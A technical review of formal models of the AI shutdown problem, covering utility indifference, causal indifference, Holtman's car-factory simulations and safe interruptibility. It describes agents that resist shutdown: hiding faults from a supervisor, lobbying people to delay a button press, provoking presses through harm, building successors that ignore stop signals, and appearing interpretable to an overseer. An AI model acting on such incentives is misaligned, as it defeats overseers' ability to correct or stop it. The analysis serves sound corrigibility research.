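# How models of AI shutdown represent the human's reaction to the agent

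## The shutdown game and three ways a human reaction can be called independent

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI agent that stops when a person tells it to, does not tamper with that person's decision, and otherwise does its work competently. It is part of the wider topic of corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people correct it, alter it or turn it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and a small formal model of the shutdown case, and later writers still compare their own models with it.

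The difficulty arises because an agent can achieve more of almost any goal by running than by standing idle, so an agent able to work this out has a reason to keep people away from its off switch. A programmer can halt a weak program with a line of code, but that is no longer reliable once an agent can consider disabling the line, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a second agent that has no button. The button stands for correction generally, and Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to fit literal buttons to such systems. Here, "press" will mean that the human presses the button or tells the agent to stop in some other way.

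Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the existing theorems support fears of catastrophe only with substantial further assumptions, which still need a defence. Thorstad would also drop the usual ban on the agent causing a press of the shutdown button, since an agent whose acts would lead to disaster might do well to invite a press. However large the danger, a formal version of the problem has to include someone who can press the button and specify how that person's decision depends on what the agent does. The human's policy for the button, called the response rule, gives the probability of a press for each thing the human may observe.

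### The three-step model

In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent first takes an act, a1, from a finite set. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone. The agent makes an observation, o, which reveals at least whether they pressed it, and then takes a second act, a2, which ends the run. A utility function U(a1, o, a2) scores the whole run. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) contrasts this with the more common set-up, in which a reward function scores the immediate effect of each act.

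The human enters through a single expression, p(o; a1), the probability that an agent which has taken act a1 will then observe o. The agent has one such distribution for every act open to it. It plans backwards. For each first act and each observation it finds the best second act, A2(a1, o), and it then picks the first act with the highest expected utility:

A1 = the a1 that maximises Σ p(o; a1) × U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)), summing over all observations o.

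Two scores go into U. The task utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not fully trust it, which is why they want a button at all. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down after a press. Soares and colleagues take U_S as given while admitting that this is unrealistic: an agent halfway through constructing a building cannot safely let go of all its machinery at once, and nobody has a good definition of what it should do instead. The task is to combine the two scores into one U that meets five desiderata:

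1. After a press, the agent does best by shutting down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build helpers and successors only so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious combination is to use U_N if nobody presses and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that shutting down after a press earns a fixed amount c, and that doing anything else after a press earns less. The agent will then meet the first desideratum, but the second and third depend on c. Take a default act and a manipulative act which is worse at the task but lowers the chance of a press. Let q be the probability of no press after the default act, and δ the amount by which manipulation raises that probability. Let v be the task utility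 of the manipulative act when nobody presses, and χ the task utility that the agent gives up by choosing it over the default. Subtracting one expected utility from the other shows that the agent manipulates exactly when

δ × (v − c) > q × χ.

The left side of the inequality is what the agent gains by running in cases where it would otherwise have stopped, and the right side is what it loses by manipulating in cases where it would have run anyway. If c is low enough, the inequality holds and the agent gives up some utility to avoid the press. If c is too high, the agent gives up utility to cause a press instead. Soares and colleagues consider this second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it. They propose utility indifference, which corrects the agent's utility so that it values a press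 as much as no press.

### The disclosure example

An invented example puts numbers on this. An agent plans a change to some system, and the change is faulty with probability 0.5. Shutdown is worth 0 to the agent. It has three options:

- It can disclose, that is, make the change openly and report everything needed to judge it. Its task utility is then 8 if the change is sound and 4 if the change is faulty and the human lets it run. The human presses exactly when the change is faulty.
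- It can hide, making the same change while concealing the evidence of any fault. Concealment takes some effort, so the task utility falls to 7 for a sound change and 3 for a faulty one. The human never presses.
- It can do a small job instead, which scores 6.5 in either case. The human presses half the time, for reasons that have nothing to do with the change or the job.

An ordinary maximiser of expected utility multiplies these out.

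| Option | Sound change (probability 0.5) | Faulty change (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 8, no press | 0, press | 4 |
| Hide | 7, no press | 3, no press | 5 |
| Small job | 6.5, or 0 after a press | 6.5, or 0 after a press | 3.25 |

So the agent hides. If the change runs, hiding earns one point less than disclosing, whether the change is sound or faulty, so the agent hides only because of how hiding affects the human. The inequality gives the same result. With disclosure as the default act, δ is 0.5, v is 5 (the average of 7 and 3), c is 0 and q is 0.5. χ is 3, because a disclosed change that draws no press is always sound and so earns 8. The left side is therefore 2.5 and the right side is 1.5.

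The result depends on the numbers. Disclosing would be better for the agent than hiding if shutdown were worth more than 2 to it, or if the chance of a fault were below one in four. The result does not require the agent to bear the human any ill will. Its task utility still awards 4 points for leaving a faulty change running, though the human would rather stop the change, and it correctly predicts when the human will press. The 4 never enters the maximiser's sum, because after disclosure the human presses in every case where the agent would have earned it. The 4 does matter to an agent that in some way leaves the press out of its calculation.

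### Observing a press and setting one

There are two different ways to disregard the press, and they rest on the distinction in the theory of causation between conditioning on a variable and intervening on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the distinction with a gas grill, on which the height of the flame depends on the gas and the igniter, and the gas depends on a knob. Someone who sees a low flame on a lit grill can condition on the flame and infer that the knob is set to low. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match also gets a flame, but learns nothing about the knob, because the flame no longer depends on it. This is an intervention, which replaces the rule that normally determines the flame with a stipulated value and leaves every other rule unchanged. The probability of Y after observing that X has the value x is usually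 written Pr(Y | X = x), and the probability of Y after forcing X to have that value is written Pr(Y | do(X = x)).

The difference can reverse a decision. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Cheryl unknowingly has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. The deficiency raises her probability of eating a banana from 0.1 to 0.9 and, separately, her probability of a migraine, also from 0.1 to 0.9. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine −20. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she does not. With these conditional probabilities, the expected value is about −12 for eating and about −2.4 for abstaining, so she should not eat the banana. If she instead treats eating as an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way, because bananas do not cause her migraines. The expected value is then −4.2 for eating and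 −5.2 for abstaining, so she should eat it.

The difference between observing and forcing also matters for the button. Suppose the agent in the disclosure example has disclosed, and asks how likely a fault is if nobody presses. If it observes that nobody has pressed, the probability is 0, because this human presses at every fault. If somebody has jammed the button so that it can't be pressed, the probability is still 0.5, because jamming the button does not fix a faulty change. Under the other two options, the human either never presses or presses for unrelated reasons. The agent then learns nothing from the absence of a press, so the probability is 0.5 whether it observes that absence or imagines forcing it. The two probabilities differ only when the human is reacting to something real about the change, which is presumably the case a shutdown button is meant for.

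When the system contains several decision-makers, the timing of an intervention must also be specified. *Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguishes interventions made before the parties choose their policies, which they know about and can adapt to, from interventions made afterwards, which they can't. Suppose an engineer quietly disconnects the button after the agent has settled on hiding. The agent keeps hiding, even though this is now pointless and leaves it worse off. If the engineer announces the disconnection beforehand, the agent no longer has a reason to hide, and the human may want some other safeguard before letting the agent start. Describing the press as set from outside therefore leaves open what the agent and the human know about it.

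### Three senses of independence

Models of shutdown can treat the human's reaction as independent of the agent in at least three senses. The literature has no common names for these senses, so the labels below are this report's own.

*Action-independence* holds when the probability of a press is the same whatever the agent does: p(press; a) = p(press; b) for any two acts a and b. An example is a laboratory that cuts the power to its machines every Friday evening. Under action-independence, δ is 0 in the inequality above, so an agent never gains by giving something up to influence the human. But action-independence describes supervisors poorly, because their job requires them to attend to the agent's conduct.

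*Policy-independence* is weaker. The press may depend on the act the human observes, but not on the policy or goal that produced it. If two agents with different goals do the same thing in front of the same person, the person is equally likely to stop either one. Formally, Pr(press | what the human observes, the agent's policy) = Pr(press | what the human observes), so a single response rule applies to every agent a designer might build.

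*As-if independence* is a property of the agent's reasoning. Whether the human presses the shutdown button depends on what the agent does, and the agent may know this, but it ranks its options as if the press did not depend on them. The clearest example is causal indifference, which scores acts as if outside factors determined the press, so influencing the human adds nothing to an act's score.

Action-independence does not strictly imply policy-independence. If a human read the agent's source code before the run, decided on that basis whether to press the button, and then ignored everything the agent did, their reaction would be independent of the agent's actions but would depend on its policy. As-if independence concerns only how the agent ranks its acts. It is compatible with any response rule, so we cannot infer how people will respond from the fact that an agent has it.

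The 2015 model drops action-independence but keeps policy-independence. The function p takes the agent's act as an argument, and the results about manipulation concern acts that raise or lower the probability of a press. But a1 is the only parameter of p(o; a1), and the distribution is fixed before anyone chooses U. When Soares and colleagues replace one U with another to see whether the agent behaves better, the programmers in the model still press the button at the same rates after the same acts.

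This is a little odd, since the programmers who write U are also the people at the button, and they are better placed than anyone to judge what kind of agent they are watching. Soares and colleagues come close to this point when they remark that not every act that lowers the chance of a press is manipulative. Their example is an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new helper corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that the agent is corrigible too. The programmers are drawing a conclusion about the agent's character, but the model can represent that conclusion only as a lower probability of a press given that one act. An agent that took the same trouble purely for show would get the same probability.

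One fair defence of the simplification is that the theorems do not assume any particular p, so a modeller who thinks people would treat a differently designed agent differently can supply a different p for each design. But the model does not include a way to find the new p, so a comparison of two designs then depends on numbers from outside the model.

Policy-independence is common in other papers too. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, states it as an explicit condition: two agents that take the same action cause the same outcomes even if their goals differ (allowing for some chance that no goal update takes place). Hudson proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into one that accepts updates. The proof that the conversion does not reduce performance needs this condition, though the proof that the converted goal is corrigible does not. If people treat an agent with the converted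 goal differently from one with the original goal, even when the two act alike, the proof no longer shows that they perform equally well.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a causal diagram in which the agent's first decision influences the human's request, the request is an input to the agent's second decision, and that decision influences whether the agent shuts down. They include the human's utility in the model, which Soares and colleagues did not, and they allow the human any response rule, rational or not. Their model is more general than *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), where an agent unsure of the human's utility may act, switch itself off or wait for the human to decide. But Carey and Everitt treat the human's request as a fixed function of its causes rather than an optimised decision, so changing the agent's policy does not change the function.

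This reflects a common assumption in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) observes, the standard theory takes the environment to be fixed independently of the agent's policy. A person at a shutdown button is then treated as part of that environment. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study how learning algorithms behave when rewards or transitions may depend on the policy itself. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, point out that in a game one must consider dependencies between the players' strategies as well as those between events in the environment. An arrow from the agent's action to the button press represents a dependence between events. If the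 human chooses a response rule in light of the agent's policy, there is also a dependence between strategies, which a model can omit even if it includes the arrow.

A more recent formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley has the same structure as the 2015 model. As Thorstad presents it, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, and the button is then pressed with probability g; try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f; or press the button itself, which raises it to h. These probabilities depend on the agent's act and are given in advance. Thornley proves, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects after no press to what it expects after a press.

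Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has yet asked the agent to stop, and adds an earlier step at which a human may do so. A request to stop is evidence that continuing is dangerous, and an agent that treats it as evidence may well come to prefer shutdown. This seems right for agents whose goals include the things people are worried about, but Thorstad accepts that the argument would not apply to an agent largely unconcerned with human preferences. It would not apply to the agent in the disclosure example either, because that agent scores 4 for running its change openly and 0 for stopping, even if it is convinced that the change is faulty.

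The extra step also does not specify what determines the human's readiness to make a request. In the disclosure example, the agent prefers hiding only because the human never presses after it hides. Never pressing is sensible if the human assumes that a silent agent has nothing to report. But a human who knew that this agent hides whenever hiding benefits it would still put the chance of a fault at one half after it stayed silent, and might well press.

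## Agents made indifferent to whether the button is pressed

When a designer cannot change how people react to an agent, indifference methods adjust the agent's utility instead. They leave the human's response rule unchanged and make the agent value a press and no press equally, so it gains nothing by steering the human toward either choice.

### A fixed payoff for shutting down

The simplest adjustment is to pick a better number for c, the agent's payoff for shutting down after a press. Soares and colleagues prove two theorems about this choice. Theorem 1 covers the case already described, in which c is too low and the agent manipulates people to avoid a press. Rearranging the inequality for manipulation gives a threshold of c = v − qχ/δ, which is 2 in the disclosure example.

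Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which c is so high that the agent gives up task utility to provoke a press. In the disclosure example, disclosure already makes a press as likely as any option can, so suppose the agent could also stage an alarming incident after which the human is certain to press. The incident is worth c to the agent and disclosure is worth 4 + 0.5c, so the agent stages the incident when c exceeds 8.

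Any payoff between 2 and 8 would therefore make this agent disclose. The range is wide partly because hiding loses the agent some utility. Soares and colleagues note that the less utility manipulation loses, the closer c has to be to the task utility available when nobody presses the button. If hiding lost no utility here, it would be worth 6 and the lower limit would rise to 4. A payoff fixed in advance also stops making the agent indifferent when its prospects change. If an agent that starts out indifferent wins a lottery, it expects more from running than from stopping, so it has a reason to prevent a press. If its prospects get much worse instead, it has a reason to cause one.

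The difficulty does not depend on the details of the three-step model. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a button press, even when this means giving up something else they value. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, credits Thornley with the direction of the effect and writes it as a function of v, people's propensity to override the agent. The agent expects to achieve X* − d(v), where X* is what it would achieve if nobody ever overrode it and d(v) is the expected loss from overrides. With everything else fixed, d rises with v, so the agent benefits when people become less inclined to press. Clark's condition is that the agent sees no corrective value in an override. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes could gain from a higher v, but the agent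 in the disclosure example could not, because it scores higher when a faulty change runs than when the human stops it.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building agents that are not indifferent to shutdown but have it as their only final goal. Such an agent would be useless if it could shut down at once, so the designers place barriers between it and shutdown, and remove them after it has completed tasks for people. Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing. They also discuss a failure they call entrenchment, in which an agent told to make a thousand paperclips keeps spending resources to make sure that it has succeeded. They expect a shutdown-seeking agent to avoid this because it can't act after it has shut down. The barriers can also serve as tripwires. If the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic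 lock, an agent that learns to hack will open the safe and shut itself down.

Theorem 2 raises an obvious objection. People press the button when an agent does harm, so an agent can get them to press it by doing harm. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is less serious than it looks. They discuss the related worry that the agent would disempower people before shutting down, and reply that a plain attempt at shutdown is more reliable and that people who notice the plan can let the agent stop. But this reply assumes that people respond in a particular way. If they shut down any agent that starts to look threatening, making a threat may take the agent less effort than doing the work they wanted, and if they refuse, the agent has a reason to escalate. The safe avoids this dilemma only because no human decides whether the agent stops. The agent stops when it acquires a capability, whatever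 people think of its conduct.

### The correction term

Instead of guessing one value for c, Soares and colleagues let the payoff for shutdown vary with the agent's first act, adapting a technique of Stuart Armstrong's. The combined utility is

- U_N(a1, o, a2) if nobody presses;
- U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if somebody presses.

They choose f so that both cases have the same expected value after every first act:

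E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1),

and therefore

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The first term of f is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second term subtracts the utility it would have expected from shutting down. As a result, the agent neither loses nor gains expected utility from a press.

After a press, f adds the same amount to every option for the agent's second act, so it does not change which option is best. The agent therefore picks whatever U_S ranks highest, and this choice fixes f. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the values in f depend on the second act, which depends on U, which contains f. Theorem 3 follows, stating that after a press the agent acts as a pure maximiser of U_S and shuts down.

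To obtain Theorem 4, let p be the probability of a press after the act a1. The expected utility of a1 is then

(1 − p) × E[U_N | no press; a1] + p × (E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)) = E[U_N | no press; a1].

The two bracketed cases are equal by construction, so p drops out. The agent would not give up any task utility, however little, merely to make a press more or less likely. By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first act exactly as a maximiser of U_N would if it believed nobody would press, and it continues to act like one if nobody does.

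This is close to as-if independence, since the response rule no longer determines how much weight each case gets. But the rule still determines what the agent can infer from the button not being pressed, and in the disclosure example that inference changes the agent's choice.

| Option | Chance of a fault, given no press | Value to the indifferent agent | Value to the ordinary maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
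| Disclose | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Hide | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Small job | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.25 |

The indifferent agent discloses, as its designers would want, but for a poor reason. After disclosure, the human presses the button exactly when the change is faulty, so in every case without a press the change is sound and scores 8. The agent therefore ranks disclosure as if disclosing made the change sound. If the change is faulty and the human stops it, the correction term still gives the agent 8.

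This result may not hold if the human is less attentive. Suppose that after disclosure the human catches a fraction r of faults and never presses the button when there is no fault. The probability of a fault given no press is then (1 − r)/(2 − r), and disclosure is worth 8 − 4(1 − r)/(2 − r). This is 8 if the human catches every fault, 6 if the human catches none, and 6.5, the same as the small job, at r = 0.4. An agent would therefore take the small job if its supervisor missed more than 60 per cent of faults. Although the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, its choice depends heavily on which faults lead the human to press it.

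### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues illustrate the defect with a coin toss. U_N gives the agent 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or first build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. Watching has an expected utility of 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected task utility given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

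The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it ensures that the button is pressed whenever the outcome is bad, and the correction term then rewards the agent as if the outcome had been good. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what the agent would expect on learning that it had done it. David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, but they leave the question open.

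The same reasoning leads the agent to favour long shots. Add to the disclosure example a reckless change that works one time in a hundred and scores 9 when it does, and suppose the human presses the button at every fault. The agent values the reckless change at 9, more than the careful change. If the human always presses in time, the result is mostly wasted effort and many presses, but it is worse if a fault does damage before anyone can react.

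An agent that cannot build an arm to press the button may be able to use people instead. Soares and colleagues note that it could commit to destructive acts whenever something disappointing happens, so that the programmers press the button in exactly those cases. Conversely, if people tend to press the button after events that are very good news according to U_N, the agent has an incentive to change that tendency, because such presses remove good outcomes from the cases it averages over. Utility indifference therefore removes the incentive to change the overall probability of a press, but not the incentive to change which events lead to one.

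### Successors that ignore shutdown

Theorem 6 concerns machines and software that the agent builds. Suppose the agent's first act can be A or B, where A has a task utility higher by ε if nobody presses the button, and B has a shutdown utility higher by D if somebody does. The indifferent agent prefers A, however small ε is and however large D is, because by Theorem 4 it compares acts only on their task utility given that nobody presses the button.

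Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that begins a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machinery halt when somebody presses the button takes a little extra time. The agent won't spend that time, even if U_S very severely punishes the outcome in which the agent stops and the machinery does not. If the machinery ignores the press, expected shutdown utility falls by D, but the correction term f subtracts D less, so the loss cancels. Skipping the work also raises the bonus in f by ε, so the agent expects a net gain even if people shut it down.

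Two of the desiderata conflict here. One requires the agent to preserve shutdown behaviour in whatever it builds, while another requires it otherwise to maximise U_N, and a true maximiser of U_N would take the extra ε. Telling the agent to preserve shutdown behaviour above all else would not help, since it might then use large amounts of resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but it still leads agents to act as if they had false beliefs and to accept bad gambles.

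### Lobbying in a simulated car factory

The correction term is also undefined when a press is certain. Suppose the agent considers threatening the human with a gun, and the human would be sure to press the button in response. To score the threat, the agent needs the expected task utility given that nobody presses. That condition has probability zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero. An agent that reasons by logical deduction also has a problem, because the absence of a press contradicts what it knows about the human, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including unlimited task utility.

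When the threatened human is very likely but not certain to press the button, the calculation avoids division by zero but can give a worse answer. If the human presses 999 times in 1,000, the threat's score depends entirely on the one remaining case, in which the human may well have given in.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman encountered the undefined value in ordinary operation. Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps and predicts its small universe perfectly. In each step, it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. The people in this universe gradually turn against petrol cars and, if the agent does nothing to influence them, press a button at the end of step six. After that, each new petrol car is worth −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby people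 to press the button earlier or later. A parameter called lobbying power sets how many steps one act of lobbying shifts the button press.

An uncorrected agent lobbied for delay at every positive lobbying power tested. At a power of 1, where each act of lobbying delays the press by one step, it held off the press until the end of the run. At powers of 1.5 and above, no press came within the 25 steps. Holtman could stop the lobbying by adjusting the payoff, but only at one exact value. With a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent didn't lobby if an electric car was worth 2 after the press. If a car was worth 1.5, it lobbied for a later press, and if a car was worth 2.5, it lobbied for an earlier one. Someone would have to find the exact value before starting the agent, because if people chose it at the time of the press, the agent could lobby them about the choice.

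Holtman then tried the 2015 correction. Because the agent foresees the press with certainty, the expected task utility given no press is undefined at the step where the agent needs it. The simulator used zero instead, and the agent started lobbying again. No other constant would have produced the required balance. Dropping the two conditions, "given no press" and "given a press", worked better, but at high lobbying power the agent began to lobby for an earlier press. This version of the correction re-evaluates the agent's last action. If that action was lobbying, its nine petrol cars count as +2 each under the old reward and −2 each under the new one, and the agent receives the difference as a bonus of 36. Because the agent discounts later rewards, this bonus is worth more to it if the press comes earlier.

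Holtman's own correction starts from the state x in which people have just pressed, and looks only forward:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

V_N(x) is what an agent with the pre-press reward could earn from state x onwards, and V_S(x) is the same value for the post-press reward. The agent does not have to suppose that a foreseen press did not happen. The corrected agent did not lobby at any of the powers shown, from 0.2 to 5. It built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric ones after the people pressed the button. The agent could have influenced the people's deliberations throughout, so this result did not depend on assuming action-independence.

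The new correction also changes the agent's behavior in the coin example. Holtman let the agent gamble on either doubling one step's production or reducing it to zero, with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. The agent with the 2015 correction gambled at every win probability from 0.3 to 0.7. Holtman's agent was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled only above that, which is correct for the gamble by itself. It still built the arm whenever it gambled, because the arm took no resources to build and the agent couldn't gamble without it. Holtman proposes making the arm take substantial resources to build and letting the agent gamble without one.

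The agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced the factory's output by 1 per cent in that step. It was indifferent if output stayed the same, and it pressed or disabled the button if doing so raised output by 1 per cent. Indifference gives the agent no reason to leave the button alone, so the designer has to add one, for instance by making the button hard to reach.

The corrected agent also invests as if no one were going to press the button. In one run, it gave up production in step six to build an improved petrol line, although it correctly predicted that people would press the button before it could use the line. In another, it did not give up even one car to keep its ability to build electric cars, which it would need after the press. Holtman added a penalty that applies whenever the agent could not earn a minimum reward after the press. The penalty also stopped the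 agent from building a second petrol-car line that ignored stop signals. It would not prevent a line that makes only petrol engines, because the post-press reward counts finished cars.

Holtman disputes part of what Soares and colleagues conclude about successors. In their model, the utility function is outside the world and nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In Holtman's model, the reward function is a physical part of the world, and the agent may lose it or rewrite it. Holtman proves that the corrected agent then has an incentive to preserve even the part of its reward function that takes effect after a press, if there is some chance of a press. This is a good answer to the worry that an agent will remove its own shutdown behaviour, but it helps less with the construction machinery, which never contained the agent's reward function.

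The proof that the corrected agent behaves as intended also needs a condition on how people react. The same act in the same circumstances must have the same consequences whether the agent carries the full reward function, only the pre-press part or only the post-press part. People are part of the simulated universe, so for them this condition is policy-independence. Without it, Holtman found, the agent can gain from sabotage. It builds a device that inspects the agent's reward function and disrupts electric-car production if it finds only the post-press part. The device never goes off in the real factory, where the agent keeps its full reward function, but it does in the imagined future that defines V_S(x). This lowers V_S(x) and raises the correction, which gives the agent a reason to lobby for an earlier press.

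A person who read the agent's code and treated some reward functions worse than others could have the same effect as the device. Holtman's final version removes the problem by computing both values for an agent that physically carries the full reward function, so a detector finds the same reward function in both cases. The proof still assumes that the agent can keep its reward function intact. Holtman also acknowledges that an agent may satisfy all the desiderata and still lobby people for reasons unrelated to the button.

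### Learners whose actions people override

All these agents know before they act how people will respond. A learning agent has to find this out from experience, and if people interrupt it during training, the interruptions become part of that experience. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked which learning algorithms would learn to avoid or seek interruption as a result.

Their answer depends on how an algorithm estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard method, looks for values that satisfy

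Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, γ discounts the future, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that actually comes next instead of the best one. Imagine a delivery robot whose shortest route passes an operator who often takes over the steering and sends it back. Sarsa counts the operator's steering as part of what happens on that route, and may learn to go another way. Q-learning values the route as if the robot would keep the wheel.

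*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets out Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility. An interruption scheme makes any policy interruptible by sometimes replacing its actions. A learner is safely interruptible if, in the long run, what it learns under the scheme would be optimal without further interruptions. Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough. The probability that an interruption takes effect may approach 1 over time, but people cannot interrupt the agent constantly from the start, or it would never learn the task.

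The definition makes strong assumptions about the human. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with a fixed alternative. The same scheme applies to every policy, so the human does not respond to what kind of agent is learning. The human only takes control of the agent's actions and does not end the run or change the reward.

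*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes one in which the agent can use a button to escape an off switch. If being switched off gives a return of 0, the agent has a reason to prevent it when it expects a positive return from continuing, and a reason to cause it when it expects a negative one. It has no reason to do either only when it expects a return of exactly 0. The finding that Q-learning is safely interruptible applies when people override the agent's action, but not when they hold the agent in place. The paper also says that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward, are not safely interruptible as they stand, although a simple modification sometimes helps. Developers now rely heavily on these methods to train language-model agents, so the Q-learning result gives little direct assurance about those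 agents.

Later work relaxed the assumptions in two ways. The 2017 paper on decentralised learning extended the definition to many agents learning together, where interruptions may change the joint policy they learn. Langlois and Everitt replaced the fixed scheme with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because this probability can depend on π, the model allows the human to react to the whole policy. In one of their examples, a supervisor tries to interpret a neural network's internal activations and lets the network proceed only if satisfied. They then asked what each of four learning objectives would lead to in the long run.

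| Objective | Method | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the reward actually received | Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep what scores well | Takes full account of them |
| Satisfy the Q-learning equation | Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Value later actions as the policy chose them | One generalisation of Sarsa | Ignores them |
| Value later actions as people let them happen | Another generalisation of Sarsa | Takes account of later overrides; may have no stable solution |

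An algorithm that takes full account of overrides can respond to a supervisor in two ways. It may steer towards situations with less supervision, for example by hiding or by disabling the off switch in advance. It may also shape the policy to trigger fewer overrides, as when a network comes to look interpretable to an overseer when it isn't. A supervisor who reads activations is vulnerable to this second response, but models that assume policy-independence leave it out.

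The proof for Q-learning is that its equation contains the reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, but not P_A, which describes how the human changes the agent's actions. The solution is therefore the same whatever the human does to those actions. This holds even if the human reacts to the entire policy, a case that Orseau and Armstrong's scheme did not cover. Choosing Q-learning thus gives as-if independence without computing a correction term. Langlois and Everitt also point out the drawback that an agent that ignores overrides will equally ignore damage to its own motors, because the algorithm handles both as cases where the action carried out differs from the one chosen.

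Earlier researchers had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about another one. The table contradicts this, since one version of Sarsa ends up behaving like Q-learning. Whether an intervention changes the agent's action or its state matters more. In the model of Langlois and Everitt, the next state depends only on the current state and the action carried out. If a supervisor's intervention has lasting effects, such as confiscating the robot or ending the run, the modeller has to include them in the state transitions, and Q-learning adapts to those like any other algorithm. It would therefore ignore an operator who grabs the steering wheel, but learn to avoid one who switches off the engine permanently.

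## Agents that reason as if they could not affect the press

Utility indifference lets the agent treat the absence of a press as evidence that the world is in a good state. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also makes the agent reason as if it could not affect the press, but does so by having it consider what would happen if something outside both it and the human fixed the button's position.

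### Setting the button from outside

A causally indifferent agent scores each first act twice. It supposes that the button stays up whatever anyone does, and works out the task utility it would then expect. It also supposes that the button goes down whatever anyone does, and works out the shutdown utility. It then adds the two with fixed weights:

V(a1) = q × E[U_N | do(no press); a1] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press); a1].

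The designer picks a number q between 0 and 1 in advance, and q need not match the real chance that nobody presses the button. Before its second act, the agent still sees whether the button was pressed, so it shuts down after a press.

In the disclosure example, shutdown is worth 0 after every act, so only the no-press term matters. Holding the button up does not repair a faulty change, so disclosure is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Hiding is worth 5 and the small job is worth 6.5, so the agent takes the small job. An ordinary maximiser hides, and a utility-indifferent agent discloses.

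Disclosure also had a value of 6 for the utility-indifferent agent when its supervisor caught no faults. The causally indifferent agent uses that value however attentive the supervisor is. It does not account for the supervisor stopping bad changes, so it does not choose a risky change even when the supervisor would reliably catch the fault.

Reasoning this way also removes the problem of the coin and the mechanical arm. If the agent supposes that the button stays up regardless, the coin is still fair and the expected task utility is 5 with or without the arm, so the agent won't build the arm if doing so loses any utility. The value of the reckless change, which has a 1 per cent chance of success, drops from 9 to 0.09 if failure scores nothing. The calculation also never divides by zero, because an agent can suppose the button is held up even when a press is certain.

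### Preparing for shutdown without reporting to the human

Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to prepare for being stopped. Take again the choice between an act A, with ε more task utility if nobody presses, and an act B, with D more shutdown utility if somebody does. A utility-indifferent agent chose A however large D was. A causally indifferent agent chooses B whenever

(1 − q) × D > q × ε.

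When task utility and shutdown utility have equal weight, the agent that writes software for construction machinery will take the extra time to make the machinery obey a press of the shutdown button if disobedient machinery would reduce shutdown utility more than the delay would reduce task utility.

Carey and Everitt prove a version of this. To prove that utility indifference yields an obedient agent, they must assume that every first action the agent might favour leaves it able to obey later. For causal indifference, they need only assume that some obedient policy exists, because the agent will then look for it. Both proofs also make a stronger assumption that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever they expect letting the agent continue to be worse than stopping it.

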